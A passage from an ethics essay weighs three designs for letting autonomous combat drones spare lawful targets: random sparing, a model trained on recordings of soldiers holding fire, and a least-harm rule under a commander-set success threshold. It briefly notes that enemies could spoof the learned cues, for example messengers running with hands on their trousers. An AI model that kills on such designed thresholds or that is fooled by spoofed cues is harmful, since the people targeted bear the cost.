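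Programming a weapon to spare 10% of permitted targets at random also has practical problems. If the software draws a new number each time it detects a man, he has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving three encounters. To spare him permanently, it would have to recognise him when it detected him again. A commander who needs a certain number of targets destroyed could also make up for those spared by launching about 11% more drones.

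A drone that uses a random number to decide whether to hold fire poses a problem for Shany and Shereshevsky, because they would welcome a soldier's whim, and a random number is about the closest a machine can come to one. They could reply that a person's choice matters and an open outcome does not. That position is consistent, but it gives unpredictability no value of its own, and they would have to explain why a soldier's choice is valuable when he makes it for no reason.

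### Learning from recorded mercy

A second drone could learn restraint from people. Engineers would collect recordings from rifle scopes and gun cameras in which a soldier had a clear, permitted shot and did not take it, and train a model to predict when that happens. The model might pick up cues that no committee would have listed, such as a towel or a hand at the waist. The drone would save some lives and respond to at least some of the circumstances that lead people to hold fire.

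The recordings would not show whether a soldier held his fire out of mercy or because he was a poor shot, as Orwell was. Mercy may also be rare. If soldiers spare one lawful target in a hundred, software that always fires will agree with them 99% of the time, so engineers would have to score the software separately on the cases where soldiers held back.

The model could learn the wrong pattern even from genuine acts of mercy. If soldiers more often spare men who look like their own brothers, a drone trained on their decisions will too. Shany and Shereshevsky warn that a machine that imitates people may copy their fear, revenge and hatred as well as their restraint. Coded rules could block attacks on civilians that resulted from something like hatred, but they would not correct biased mercy, because every man the drone failed to spare would be a lawful target. An enemy who discovered what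 makes the drone hold fire could also train his messengers to fake it, for example by running with their hands on their trousers.

Zając argues that if a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of someone who really values protecting civilians, then for practical purposes it is pursuing that goal. By this standard, it would not matter that the drone feels nothing. The standard is reasonable but hard to meet for mercy, because the behaviour would have to match even in situations unlike any in the recordings. The imitation is most likely to fail in those situations, which are also the ones for which people wanted discretion.

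### Using the least force the mission allows

A third drone has orders to keep the enemy from crossing a bridge for six hours while doing as little harm as possible. It finds an enemy soldier eating lunch on the far bank, and its software estimates the results of three options. The estimates in this example are invented.

| Option | Chance that the bridge stays closed | Chance that the soldier dies |
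|---|---|---|
| Keep watching him | 92% | 0% |
| Warn him by loudspeaker and fire into the ground | 96% | 2% |
| Shoot him | 99% | 90% |

The drone chooses the option with the least expected harm among those that reach a required chance of success, s:

minimise harm(a), subject to P(success | a) ≥ s

If the commander sets s, the minimum acceptable chance of mission success, at 90%, the drone leaves the soldier alone. At 95% it warns him, and at 98% it shoots him. The commander decides how much of the mission's chance of success to give up to spare enemy lives, and the drone calculates which action to take toward the soldier on the riverbank given that limit.

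This design could save many more lives than the random one, and it holds fire for a reason nearly everyone accepts, that the killing is unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved somewhat like this in Touchent's nuclear game, where it usually launched when it needed to and never launched unnecessarily. The drone would be fairly predictable, which a commander would like. It would also apply something close to Goodman's rule about needless killing, but as an order rather than a disputed reading of the law.

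Nothing else would lead the drone to spare someone. At a setting of 98%, it would shoot the soldier whether he was a volunteer or a terrified fifteen-year-old, unless someone had instructed it to weigh their deaths differently. Its restraint also depends on how the commander words the mission. If the order is to destroy all enemy forces near the bridge, using the least force necessary may still mean killing everyone there.

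It is debatable whether this drone forbears at all, because its instructions forbid unnecessary killing and sparing the soldier who is eating lunch could be called a veto. However, an ordinary veto specifies what is protected, such as a hospital or a person with raised hands. Here the commander has specified only an aim, and the drone has to judge what that aim requires in the particular case. The forbearance is partly the commander's, since he agreed to accept a lower chance of success. The drone supplies the discretion that he cannot exercise because he has never seen the soldier.

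### Whether armies would want such machines

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that machines that imitated human restraint would weaken their case, mainly by reducing the worry that force would be used to the full extent the law allows. But they see few signs that any state plans to build such machines, and they doubt that states have a reason to.

That doubt is well founded for the drone that spares people at random. It is hard to imagine a general buying a weapon that lets a tenth of the enemy go for no reason, or a defence minister explaining the purchase after a spared fighter killed somebody. The drone that learns from recorded acts of mercy would be a little easier to defend, but its makers could not say in advance whom it would spare.

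States have reasons to want the drone that uses the least force. Prisoners can provide intelligence, and a town is easier to govern if the occupying army has not killed everyone it lawfully could. In Zając's account, even Grant was merciful partly for practical reasons, because he wanted a spirit of conciliation that would help bring peace. These reasons are strongest when an army controls the ground and has time. In a large battle that they might lose, commanders would probably set the chance of success required for restraint so high that the drone would shoot nearly every lawful target.
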